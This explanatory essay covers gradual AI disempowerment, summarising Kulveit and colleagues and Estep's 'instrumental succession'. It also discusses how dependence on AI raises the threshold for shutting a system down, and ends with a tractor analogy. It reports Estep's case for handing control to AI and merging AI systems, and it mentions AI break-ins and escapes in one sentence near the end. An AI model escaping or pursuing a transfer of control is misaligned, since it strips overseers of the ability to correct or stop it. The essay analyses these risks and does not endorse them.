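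### Giving up control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could keep their property and votes on paper but lose them in practice. This could happen without any AI system seizing anything or even wanting power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. The losses reinforce one another, because a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on influencing a government that no longer needs people's taxes.

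*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) places the change inside the organisations that run AI. Preston Estep observes that companies already do for their models what theorists feared AI would do for itself. They protect the models from interference, supply them with money, chips and energy, and make them more capable. He expects the models to take over this work as people delegate it, as a self-driving system might learn from a driver until the steering wheel no longer did anything. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its engineers now mostly direct and review the work, and Estep doubts that human review can remain meaningful once the models exceed people's ability to check them.

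Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of control as a catastrophe to prevent. Estep thinks a transfer of control could go well and recommends that people merge with AI, and even that the major AI systems merge into one. A single system would end dangerous competition between AIs, but people could no longer use one system to check another.

Delegation wears away the off switch without any resistance from the machine. Estep asks whether controllers would want to shut down an AI that ran critical infrastructure. If C is the cost of a shutdown and L the loss from the catastrophe it would prevent, shutting down is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe, p, satisfies

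p > C/L

If a shutdown would do a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe, it is justified once controllers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. If hospitals, payments and food deliveries all depend on the system, a shutdown might do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe, and controllers would need to think disaster at least 10 per cent likely before they acted, even though the off switch would work as well as before.

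Some people may also prefer not to use it. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees now expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Others strongly contest this view, and Amodei has rejected both the idea and Axios's account.

American farmers reached a similar point with tractors. Going back to horses in 1960 would have meant breeding about 20 million animals and returning tens of millions of acres to growing their feed, so nobody could have done it quickly. Nothing forced farmers into that position, and no single purchase looked like the moment to stop. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed visible break-ins and escapes, but a gradual handover to AI may never produce such an incident. Governments and companies could still measure their dependence on AI by running essential services without it for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators.
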